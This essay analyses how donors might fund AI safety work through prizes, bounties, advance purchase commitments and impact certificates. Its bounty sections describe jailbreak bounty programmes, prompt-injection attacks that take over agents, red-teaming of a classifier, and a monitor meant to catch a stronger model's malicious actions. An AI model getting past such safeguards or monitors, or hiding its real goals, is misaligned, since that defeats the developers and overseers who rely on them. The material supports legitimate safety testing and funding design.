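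Prizes without applications depend heavily on what the judge notices. Harms admitted that he had missed Hudson's paper when it first came out. After learning of it, he gave Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant in addition to the prize. The finished paper served as evidence that the group deserved funding for future work, and the grant will probably influence what Hudson works on next more than the prize will.

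### Proposals for more and larger prizes

OscarD argues that donors should consider more prizes for AI safety, but doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical specification for a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it. Targets with measurable results are more promising. In AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, a sponsor could ask for a monitor built from a weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions. The rules would set a minimum success rate and a limit on computing power. OscarD sees even better opportunities in hardware for verifying how people use AI chips. Prizes for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could also work, but researchers may abandon the chosen approach within a year.

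OscarD suggests annual awards or best-paper prizes at leading conferences where no one can define a precise target. These could be restricted to researchers outside the leading AI companies, who would care more about the money. However, judging would take a lot of experts' time. AI systems may eventually do some of this work, which would be a reason to pay for results later instead of assessing grant applications now.

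Prizes might also suit donors who work at AI companies. Some researchers would worry about their reputation if they took a grant from such a donor. OscarD thinks clear criteria and independent judges would reduce this worry, though not remove it. This seems right for a prize with a measurable target, but is less convincing for an annual award, since whoever appoints the judges can still influence which kinds of work win.

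The most ambitious idea is a grand prize, perhaps worth billions of dollars, for "solving alignment". A diverse panel of safety researchers would have to agree with high certainty that someone had done it. OscarD considers this proposal but doubts that one big prize is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Someone who contributed an early step might wait many years for a share of the money, and might never get one unless the rules said how to divide it.

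In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, roughly estimated what a prize on this scale would achieve. The FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed later that year, had suggested large prizes for problems such as fully reverse-engineering an image-recognition network. The benchmark was the time people have spent on the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics, calculated by taking a guess of one million hours for one of them, P versus NP, and multiplying by seven. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one fortieth of that effort, or 175,000 hours, which would add about 5% to all the time people had spent on AI safety since 2000. With a prize of $1 billion, each hour would cost about $5,700. There might be a 5% chance of attracting ten times as many hours, at about $570 each. By comparison, a researcher who earns $200,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs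 $100 an hour.

These figures are a poor measure of whether a huge prize is wasteful, because the sponsor pays the billion only if somebody wins. If nobody does, the hours cost the sponsor only as much as running and advertising the contest. If somebody solves alignment, a billion dollars would be a bargain even at $5,700 an hour, and Rethink Priorities makes a similar point. The prize should be judged by how much it would increase the chance of a solution. The Millennium Problems are weak evidence on that, because mathematicians cared about P versus NP long before there was a prize for solving it.

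The report is more persuasive on practical matters. Rethink Priorities expected a $100 million prize to attract nearly as much work as a $1 billion one, and suggested that several $10 million contests might do better, because different questions appeal to mathematicians, philosophers and experimental researchers. It also warned that a badly chosen question could draw talented people into unimportant or even harmful work. It thought the main obstacle was the lack of a question that outsiders could make progress on, that alignment researchers agreed was important, and that had a recognisable answer. OscarD's doubts four years later suggest that this has not changed much.

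### Finding people to enter

Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, also favours experimenting with prizes, but argues in his reply to OscarD that their supporters underestimate how much work it takes to find good entrants. Besides publicising the contest, an organiser has to approach likely contestants individually, make it easy for them to take part and give them quick feedback. Chen thinks the size of the prize matters much less. He considers the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten very good at finding talented writers, and was less impressed by Open Philanthropy's contests for essays on new causes and criticism, which paid far more.

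That is one person's judgement, and writing a book review is much easier than doing alignment research, but the alignment contests fit his view fairly well. The first round of the AI Alignment Prize advertised a total of $5,000 and attracted over 40 entries, while the later AI Alignment Awards advertised prizes of up to $100,000 and attracted 118. Entries rose far less than the prize money, though the contests had different rules and took place five years apart. Harms's grant round attracted over 100 applications even though he suggested a ceiling of only about $35,000, probably because applicants could get the money before they did the work.

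Prizes seem able to identify promising people, such as Turner and Thornley. Chen also believes that the winner of an essay contest run with the newsletter ChinaTalk got a job there as an editor. Nobody knows how many winners would have entered the field anyway. Organisers could investigate this by tracking people who narrowly won or narrowly missed out, since the two groups should be similar in ability. If the winners were much more likely to be working on alignment three years later, the prize probably made a difference.

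A single competition may still be a poor way to support beginners. Most of them lose, and they learn little from losing unless the judges explain why. Small payments for study and mentoring would encourage them more steadily, though some of the money would go to people who never produce anything. Established researchers may care more about recognition, as the Victorian inventors seem to have done. Chen suggests a prize like the Nobel for AI safety, with a trusted panel picking the year's best work and prestige mattering more than the money. Another commenter replied that money can help a new award become prestigious.

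## Bounties: paying for each flaw found or task delivered

A bounty pays for every valid item that anyone submits, at a price the sponsor posts in advance. Submissions are not ranked, but if two people report the same thing, sponsors usually pay only the first. Software companies have long bought reports of security holes this way. In April 2023, OpenAI began offering set amounts for each vulnerability found in its systems, as Pringle (2023) reported in *Fortune*. It had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

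Sponsors can also use bounties to buy things for their own work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has paid outsiders for tasks to use in its evaluations. A sponsor could likewise have paid a fixed bounty for each set of test questions that won the Inverse Scaling Prize.

A posted price works best when the items are similar in value and easy to check. The open-source data-transfer program curl paid roughly $500 for a minor security flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one, according to its lead developer (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). The curl team could confirm a flaw by repeating the reporter's steps. New alignment methods differ far more in value, and their value can take years to establish. If a foundation offered $5,000 for every new training method, it would receive many small variations on old ones, and nobody would spend a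 year on a difficult idea for that price. Looking for flaws also takes less time than inventing a method, so testers risk less. A large crowd will probably also try things that a small in-house team would not.

Someone who builds an evaluation task still risks having it rejected. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, has suggested letting testers first describe the problem they expect to demonstrate. The sponsor then names a price for a successful demonstration, and the tester decides whether to go ahead. This would also work for evaluation tasks, though the sponsor would have to review proposals as well as finished work.

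### The case for AI safety bounties

Gleave made this suggestion to Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, who studied AI safety bounties in the first half of 2023. Levermore meant payments for getting a model to behave harmfully, not for breaking into its developer's computers. He interviewed people at AI companies, safety groups and the bounty platform HackerOne, and concluded that such bounties were worth trying but would probably achieve less than bounties do in cybersecurity. A programmer can often patch a security hole within days, but a fault in a model may not be fixed until the next version.

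He did not expect many new insights from individual reports. But with enough reports, a developer could see which kinds of failure are most common, and striking examples might persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. Developers could also use bounties to find talented testers. Outside testers have less reason than a company's employees to go easy on its product.

Evidence on bounties was thin. The closest precedent, OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, was really a prize, because judges picked the 20 best of 1,500 entries and gave each winner $500 in credits. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and mainly blamed the way OpenAI had set up the contest. But OpenAI had spent only 1% to 10% as much time on the contest as on outside testing of GPT-4, so it may still have been worth the staff time.

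Levermore also calculated that companies on HackerOne pay roughly $50 a year per registered tester, and took this as a sign that bounties are a cheap way to find talent. This measure is misleading because fewer than 1% of the accounts have ever earned anything. With a million accounts and $57 million in payments in 2021, the average for those who earn would be at least $5,700. A better measure for sponsors is the cost of each useful finding or skilled tester.

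Bounties become riskier as models become more capable. A tester who wants to show that a model can copy itself or run a phishing campaign might do so on the open internet, whereas a professional evaluator would use a sealed environment. Levermore therefore recommended trials with a yearly safety review, and no bounties if models become too dangerous for public testing. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, told him that well-funded criminals would find the same weaknesses anyway, so it was better for well-meaning people to find them first. That argument is persuasive if the developer can fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but much less so otherwise.

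Levermore thought the most important design choices were the criteria for payment, who runs the programme and how much access testers get. Precise criteria attract skilled people and make large rewards affordable, but they are hard to write. A company can give testers quick feedback and let them look inside the model. An independent organisation would be more neutral, but it would need a donor's money and preferably the company's consent. Deeper access, such as permission to train the model further, leads to better findings but increases the risk of leaks. He combined these choices into three proposals, listed here in his order of preference.

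| Proposal | Who can take part | Reward per finding | Expected cost, excluding staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body pays for dangerous abilities that expert testers missed | Anyone | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 |
| A panel chosen by the company judges failures of its model | Anyone | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Vetted testers spend a week with a private system | About 20 people | Up to $100,000 | $260,000 |

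### What the AI companies pay for

The largest safety bounties of 2025 and 2026 use vetted testers and company judges, and pay for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer a wide range of questions that its safeguards should block. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each new one in 2024 and raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets the maximum at $35,000. The current programme has no closing date and concentrates on biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful questions and free access to its latest safeguards, and pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate.

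OpenAI's bounty programmes began as prizes, with rewards only for the first to succeed. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions and dropped the $10,000 award. These terms make sense for a company that wants to know whether its safeguards can fail at all. They were less suitable for finding every weakness, because once somebody had won, a tester who found a second, unrelated weakness had no promise of payment. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, raised the reward to $50,000, and no longer said that only the first success counts.

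OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which excludes jailbreaks. It covers, for example, text from an attacker that takes control of someone else's AI agent at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. Requiring a remedy avoids paying for problems that nobody can fix, but these include some of the problems that most worry alignment researchers. A tester who found signs that a model was hiding its real goals might have neither a concrete harm nor a remedy to report.

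The most detailed published result comes from Anthropic's test of a filtering system it built to block dangerous scientific information. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past a prototype. None got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, which was the requirement for success. Paying testers $100 an hour for 3,000 hours would have cost $300,000, whereas a sponsor that offers a bounty for complete success owes nothing for failed attempts.

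However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power, which made it impractical. Anthropic reported similar robustness for an improved version, with only a 0.38% increase in refusals, but that result came from automated tests. The bounty hunters had therefore spent their 3,000 hours attacking a system that was easier to defend than one customers would accept. Anthropic addressed this in its May 2025 bounty by having people attack an updated version.

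Companies can also work with an invited team of experts for months. OpenAI did this with the UK AI Security Institute between May and August 2025, meeting roughly weekly and building special configurations for the institute to test. OpenAI credits the institute with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in OpenAI's products. A bounty hunter working alone rarely gets this kind of help from the company, so bounties are better as an addition to expert testing than as a replacement.

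### The cost of screening

A sponsor has to review the bad reports as well as the good ones. Suppose it pays $1,000 for a valid report and spends $200 of staff time reviewing each report it receives. If a share v of the reports are valid, each valid finding costs

1,000 + 200 / v

dollars. That is $1,400 if half the reports are valid and $5,000 if one in twenty is. At one in twenty, the sponsor spends four times as much on reviewing as on rewards.

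Language models have made weak reports almost free to produce. If a sponsor pays $1,000 for each valid finding, someone who spends $1 on each report and is right 1% of the time makes an average profit of 0.01 × $1,000 − $1 = $9 per report, so it pays to send as many as possible. If each report costs the sponsor $200 to review, a thousand of them cost $200,000 in reviews and $10,000 in rewards. The sponsor gets ten valid findings at $21,000 each.

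A refundable deposit can stop this. If the sender must deposit $20 and loses it when a report is invalid, they lose an average of 0.99 × $20 = $19.80 per report, which turns the $9 profit into a loss of $10.80. A careful tester whose reports are valid half the time loses only $10 per report on average, out of an expected reward of $500.

The $20 deposit deters only people who are right less than about 2% of the time. If a valid finding is worth $5,000 to the sponsor, a report is worth reviewing only if it has at least a 5% chance of being valid, and the deposit would have to be about $52 to deter reports less likely to be valid than that. A larger deposit is harder on testers with little money. It also requires them to trust the sponsor, which would gain from rejecting good reports unless the lost deposits went to someone else, such as a charity.

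Anthropic and OpenAI instead screen people by requiring an application. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its programme was invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. This leaves the company with fewer reports to read, but it has to judge applicants by their experience, much as a grant-maker does.

### The end of curl's bounty

Curl runs on phones, cars and televisions, and Stenberg estimated in *The pressure* that it had perhaps thirty billion installations. The project started its bounty in April 2019 with help from HackerOne, and the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, later took over paying the rewards. By Stenberg's count, the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards by the time it ended. He considered it quite successful until the last year and a half.

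For most of that time, about 15% of reports were valid, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. If each review cost $200, screening costs per valid finding would have risen from about $1,300 to more than $4,000, over three times the average reward of $1,220. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that obvious machine-written junk made up about a fifth of submissions by July 2025. About 5% were valid, so roughly three quarters were wrong but not obviously machine-written. Stenberg suspected that AI tools had misled many of the people who submitted these too.

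Stenberg tried several remedies, LWN reported. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. In the end, Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which cites "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

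Stenberg had also considered charging a small fee for each report. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A refundable deposit would have much the same problems.

From March 2026, after the bounty ended, curl received about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15% to 16% of them were valid, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Almost all the reporters were using AI. AI tools had improved over the same period, and developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, so these figures don't establish that removing the money drove away the cheats. Money alone can't explain the earlier flood of reports either, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable surge at other open-source projects with bounties,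 such as Ruby and Rails. The curl case does show that people will report many real flaws without payment, at least in famous software and when AI does much of the searching.

Good reports were exhausting too. By late May 2026 the curl team was receiving more than one a day and had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities with half the release cycle still to go. Stenberg spent almost all his time checking reports, writing fixes and drafting public notices, and he worried about his colleagues' health. He wanted companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers. A deposit would not help, because these reports are worth reading. As AI makes flaws easier to find, a donor may achieve more by paying people to check and fix them than by paying for more reports.

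### When a company judges its own product

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks according to its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI's own teams assess the reports to its public programme. A company that accepts a report has to pay for it, and may have to delay a release or admit that its safeguards failed. But it also has reasons to judge reports honestly, because it wants to learn of weaknesses before criminals do, and testers whom it treats unfairly will stop helping. These reasons are weaker when a flaw would harm strangers rather than the company's customers, which is also where companies have the least commercial reason to invest in safety.

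A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell who is right. A researcher claimed to have got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some had not come from that model and the rest contained only general, already public information, as Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*. The same month, Hall (2026) wrote in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the testing group 0DIN had found 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, down from 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Testing groups benefit from publicising weaknesses, and developers from playing them down. Both accounts could also be accurate, because 0DIN may count a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer, which falls far short of the detailed answers to many questions that Anthropic requires.

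An outside panel could check a company's decisions without taking over the programme. Suppose a company rejects 200 reports, and the panel reviews a random 20 and would have accepted five. The company has probably rejected about 50 valid reports, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be half or nearly double that. At $200 a review, the check would cost $4,000.

### Confidentiality

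The companies' contracts currently make independent checks difficult. Anthropic's testers may say that the programme exists and that they take part. They need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the models and safeguards, or any jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has fixed them. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for its 2025 programmes covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

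Some of this secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak could help someone get instructions for a biological weapon, and publishing the questions would make the test useless. But the secrecy also prevents other developers from learning about a weakness their own models may share, and testers cannot show the finding to a future employer or funder. This matters because many testers care about more than money. In HackerOne's surveys, learning new skills was a stronger motive than the rewards.

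Levermore's main worry was that a bounty could pay people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have made public. One person he consulted, Akash Wasil, argued that the strange public outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 had done very little harm and had led policymakers to consult safety researchers. The public might never have heard about the outbursts if the people who noticed them had been under contract.

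Levermore recommended that companies announce a disclosure policy in advance and publish every submission that is safe to release. The curl project aims to publish all reports, including invalid ones, once it has dealt with them. An AI company could not safely do that with jailbreaks for biological weapons, but it could publish how many people took part, how long they worked, how many reports it accepted and rejected, and how quickly it fixed the flaws. For its prototype, Anthropic published how many people took part and how long they worked, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

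## Advance purchase commitments and whether promises to pay are believed

A company that posts a bounty can change the price next month. This matters little to a tester who has spent an evening on a jailbreak, but a firm that must spend years and millions of dollars before delivering anything needs a stronger promise. An advance purchase commitment provides this by binding the buyer before the research begins.

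### Why the buyer has to commit first

Suppose a donor wants 10,000 units of a device that nobody has invented, and is the only likely customer. The research would cost $5 million, and each unit would then cost $1,000 to make. Once a developer has spent the $5 million, it gains from selling at any price above $1,000, so the donor can offer $1,001. The developer would then recover only $10,000 of its $5 million. A developer who foresees this does not start, and the donor gets no devices even if it would have paid $2,000 for each. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

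This can happen even if the donor is not ruthless. If each unit is worth $1,800 to the donor and the two sides split the gain evenly, they settle on $1,400. The developer recovers only $4 million, so it stays out of a project that would have produced a net benefit of $3 million.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of the remedy, in which the donor promises a subsidy on top of the price before the firm invests. In the example, if the research is certain to succeed, a guaranteed top-up of $500 a unit brings in $5 million and the developer breaks even. If the research has a one in two chance of success, the top-up has to be $1,000, because the developer collects it only half the time. In general the developer needs a top-up of

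500 / (p × q)

dollars, where p is the probability that the research succeeds and q is the probability that the donor then pays. If p is one half and the developer gives the donor only an 80% chance of paying, the top-up rises to $1,250. The donor has to promise another $2.5 million because of its doubtful credit.

A $10 million prize would also have let a developer with a one in two chance of success break even. The advantage of a purchase is that the donor pays only for units somebody takes. Kremer and colleagues recommend that the country receiving a vaccine contribute a small part of the price, so that the donor does not pay for a product that meets the specification but nobody wants to use.

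### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-documented trial concerned pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against it. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, describe its terms in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply part of the 200 million doses poor countries would need each year, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each received a proportionate share of the $1.5 billion. According to Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, a firm that offered 50 million doses a year would get $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses.

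Tying the money to promised quantities solved a problem that simpler subsidies have. If the donors had just paid extra for each dose until the fund ran out, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected all the money, but more slowly.

Pfizer and GSK each began by promising 30 million doses a year. By 2016, annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives by early 2020. Because donors might have bought the vaccines anyway, they compared the rollout with that of the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without an advance purchase commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. This is encouraging, but it rests on a comparison with one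 other vaccine. Reviewers for the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, also called for further checks on the paper's estimates.

The effect on research is more doubtful. Two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when the donors chose the disease, and an evaluation published by Gavi concluded that the scheme had "very little influence" on how fast research progressed. The final evaluation, also published by Gavi, found no evidence that the scheme had sped up the development of new products. It did credit the scheme with encouraging multi-dose vials and showing manufacturers that poor countries were a market worth serving. Kremer and colleagues suggest that holding back some of the money may have helped attract a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, though the company also received a lot of push funding.

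The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was harsher in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020). It points out that rich countries had used a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, so its price was the obstacle for poor countries. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money, and MSF argues that they would have taken part for less. Kremer and colleagues partly agree, since both firms kept supplying after the price fell to $2.90. But they calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse the lower price, because the children who missed out would have lost far more than the donors saved.

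The original proposal was for targets such as a malaria vaccine, where most of the research still lay ahead. The pneumococcal scheme is therefore fairly good evidence that a commitment can get factories built, but it provides little evidence about whether one can get something invented. The American government's promise to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, once regulators approved it, is closer to a test of invention. Pfizer delivered within months, but it had good reason to expect enormous demand anyway and could draw on decades of publicly funded science.

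### What a donor could buy

An alignment donor would need a product that strangers can test and that somebody wants in quantity. OscarD suggests committing to buy a set number of devices that restrict a data centre to running finished models (inference), so that its owner cannot train new ones there. The idea comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and each must check that the other is not cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that hardware for such checks could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about the scenario, puts the time at one or two years.

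One design limits how quickly racks of chips can exchange data. Racks training a large model must keep sending one another updates to its parameters, whereas a rack running a finished model (inference) mostly receives questions and sends answers. Under a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and describes a working prototype from another group, Amodo.

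A purchase contract could state the speed limit, the price, the number of units and the delivery date. It would also have to address ways of getting around the speed limit, such as compressing data. The developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them only once every 30 training steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending the result. Training would be roughly ten times slower, which may not be slow enough. The buyer could hire a team to attack the device, and pay the supplier only if the team failed to train a model faster than an agreed rate.

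This seems feasible, but the technology may be too young for a bulk order. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya studies a related device that copies a data centre's traffic for inspection. He calls for a demonstration of inference-only retrofitting and says someone still has to find out whether manufacturers could make enough of the hardware. OscarD's alternative, a prize for a working prototype that meets set cost and quality standards, looks like a better first step. A donor could promise to buy 10,000 units once a prototype had survived attack.

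Data centre owners would also have to install the devices, and they have little reason to restrict their own machines unless a government requires it. A donor might therefore buy devices that nobody uses. Asking governments to pay part of the price would show whether they intended to use the devices. But a stockpile could be valuable because it was ready before anyone had signed a treaty, and strictly requiring government contributions would rule that out. Verification hardware is also only indirectly related to alignment research. It could help governments enforce an agreement that gives researchers more time, but it would not make any model behave as its developers intend.

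Mathematics can meet an even stricter test. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced a challenge to prove stronger security guarantees for a cryptographic system, with the help of AI agents. The organisers stated the problem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A donor could state a conjecture about debate in the same way. But a commitment to buy a theorem would amount to a prize, because a proof can be copied for free and there are no further units to buy.

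A general method for aligning AI systems is much harder to put into a contract. Suppose a donor promised $100 million for a training method that makes models honest. The contract would have to specify which models the method must work on, how to establish what a model believes, and how many lies are acceptable. A method might work on every model that exists when the donor signs and fail on a more capable one two years later. If the donor sets a precise test, it may have to pay for a method that passes the test without making models much more honest. If it leaves the terms vague, the developer has to rely on the donor's goodwill after spending its own money, which is the hold-up problem again.

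Kremer and colleagues want users to contribute to the price, partly because donors cannot fully specify a distant product. The equivalent for alignment research would be to pay only if AI companies adopted the method and bore some of the cost. But a company might adopt a method because it makes models more useful, and if the method failed only in rare and dangerous situations, the company might not find out until too late.

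### Making a promise credible

In Kremer and colleagues' model, the donor puts the money in escrow, where a third party holds it for one purpose. They show that if the donor can still spend the money on something else, the basic form of the commitment gives the firm no reason to invest. The firm's right to sue if anyone diverts the money helps make the promise believable.

The vaccine donors signed legally binding agreements and paid their money to the World Bank, which held it for the scheme. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the specification, so a donor who regretted the expense could not reject the vaccine.

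The FTX Future Fund offered much weaker guarantees. In September 2022 it announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its views about AI. For example, it would pay $500,000 to anyone who moved its estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI from 15% to either 7% or 35%. Contestants had until 23 December. But the fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Nick Beckstead, who had run the fund, added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. He advised contestants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023. One contestant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and had set aside five more.

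Grants were not safe either. In their resignation letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), the fund's staff warned that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes recipients who had no funding, and others who had been paid but feared they would have to give the money back. Still, a researcher who had received a grant could pay her rent while she worked, whereas the contestants had financed their own work.

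Escrow would have helped, but probably not enough. The rules left the final decision to the fund, so a contestant would have struggled to prove in court that she had changed the fund's mind. And if a donor's money turns out to come from fraud, creditors may try to recover it wherever it is held. Contestants therefore need to know where the money came from as well as who holds it. OscarD recommends offering prizes through a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. For a large prize, that organisation could hold the full amount in cash or government bonds, and independent judges could apply criteria that a court would understand. These safeguards would be excessive for a $5,000 bounty.

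### Is it better to pay later?

OscarD argues that a donor can more than double its money by paying later, but doubling it in three years requires a return of about 26% a year. A reader replied that the donor gains only if it expects a higher return than the researcher does. If the researcher could also earn 26%, or would have to pay that much to borrow, $2 million in three years is worth no more to her than $1 million today. Investors who buy impact certificates could pay her sooner, but they would want a return too.

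The donor may also disappear. A 20% chance of this each year would cancel almost all the growth, since 1.26 × 0.8 is about 1.01. A risk that high is plausible, since the Future Fund lasted only nine months. Another reader's proposal, a $1 billion fund for people who make things go well, would make its last awards in its twentieth year. Investments that can double in three years can also crash, and money in escrow reassures people only if it is in safe assets, so a donor cannot get the full benefit of both high returns and a credible promise from the same money.

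Waiting also risks missing the period when the research would matter most. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI advances so fast that alignment work begun three years from now would come too late. A donor's $1 million in AI shares might triple in that case and grow by only 20% otherwise, for an average of $1.92 million. But the money would be useful only in the slower case, which contributes 0.6 × $1.2 million = $720,000 to that average, less than the $1 million the donor has today. This matters for donors whose wealth comes from AI companies, because they will tend to be richest when there is least time left.

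A prize announced now avoids much of this problem, because researchers can start at once even if the donor pays in three years. But they will start only if they believe the promise and can support themselves in the meantime. As a compromise, the donor could put a guaranteed minimum in escrow and promise a share of any investment gains on top. In the example of the 10,000 devices, with a one in two chance of success, the donor could put enough in escrow for the $1,000 top-up, so that only a bonus would depend on the stock market.

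## Tradable impact certificates: how they work and how trials went

A researcher who must wait three years for a reward, and may never get it, could sell part of it now by issuing an impact certificate. Investors buy shares in the certificate, and she lives on their money while she works. The investors receive a share of the payment if a donor likes the result enough to pay for it, and otherwise lose their money. Donors who pay for work after seeing how it turned out are called retroactive funders, and an impact market connects them with researchers and investors.

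Paul Christiano proposed tradable impact certificates in 2014. The next year he and Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, invited people to sell them the credit for good work they had already finished, and bought some of it for small sums. No investors had backed the work beforehand, so this tested only the final purchase. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar proposal with the team behind Optimism, a network built on Ethereum. They wanted to reward free software that many people rely on, and argued that people agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Optimism has since held several rounds of awards for finished work, in which voters decide who gets the money.

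Dawn Drescher then worked out how a full market might operate. Foundations would announce what kinds of results they value, and investors would look for people who could deliver them. Foundations would not have to specify the results precisely, because investors could study the foundations' past grants and talk to their staff.

### What the buyer owns

A certificate gives its holder a share of any future payment for the project's results, but no control over the project and no right to stop anyone from using those results. If the project is a proof about debate, everyone can still read it for free. A foundation that buys the whole certificate gets the credit for having funded the proof. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls this final buyer the project's "spiritual owner" (quoted in *Manifund*, an entry in an online archive of the blog).

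Drescher compares certificates to patents, since both give investors something to own where there would otherwise be only a public good. But unlike a patent holder, who can sue people who use the invention without paying, a certificate holder usually has to hope that a foundation will buy the certificate.

| What someone can buy | What they may get back | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
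| Nothing (a donation) | Tax relief | Nothing further |
| A share in a company | Part of the profits or sale price, and usually a vote | Customers, or a buyer for the company |
| A social impact bond | Their money plus a return | Whether the project reaches a target set by contract |
| An impact certificate | Part of any later reward for one project | Whether a retroactive funder values the result |

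Social impact bonds are the funding tool most similar to impact certificates. In the first one, which began in 2010, investors paid for services to help prisoners leaving Peterborough jail in England, and the government promised to repay them if reoffending fell by an agreed amount. These bonds work when both sides can agree on a measure in advance. With a certificate, funders judge the work after it is done, which suits exploratory research better but gives investors much less assurance of being paid.

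The certificate also has to define the project clearly. In one of Drescher's examples, someone hands out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station and sells 90% of the impact. Some readers become vegans and hand out leaflets of their own. If they issue certificates too, two investors would own the same good effects. This problem is common in research. If the papers that followed up Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment eventually make models safer, certificates for those papers and for the original finding would overlap. Drescher suggests keeping certificates small, perhaps one for each paper, and having everyone with a claim to the work agree in writing on how to divide it.

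Someone could also sell the same work twice under different descriptions. The hypercert, a standard that grew out of the software company Protocol Labs, makes this harder by recording each claim publicly on a blockchain. Each entry lists who did the work, what they did and when, which effects the claim covers, and what rights the holder gets. Anyone can look for overlapping entries. The record can't prove that the work happened or did any good, so someone still has to check.

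### One project from issue to final sale

A 2023 trial by Manifund and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was probably the first impact certificate market to complete every stage. Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful forecasting projects. One was OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for university students, and Astral Codex Ten gives enough detail to trace the payments for it.

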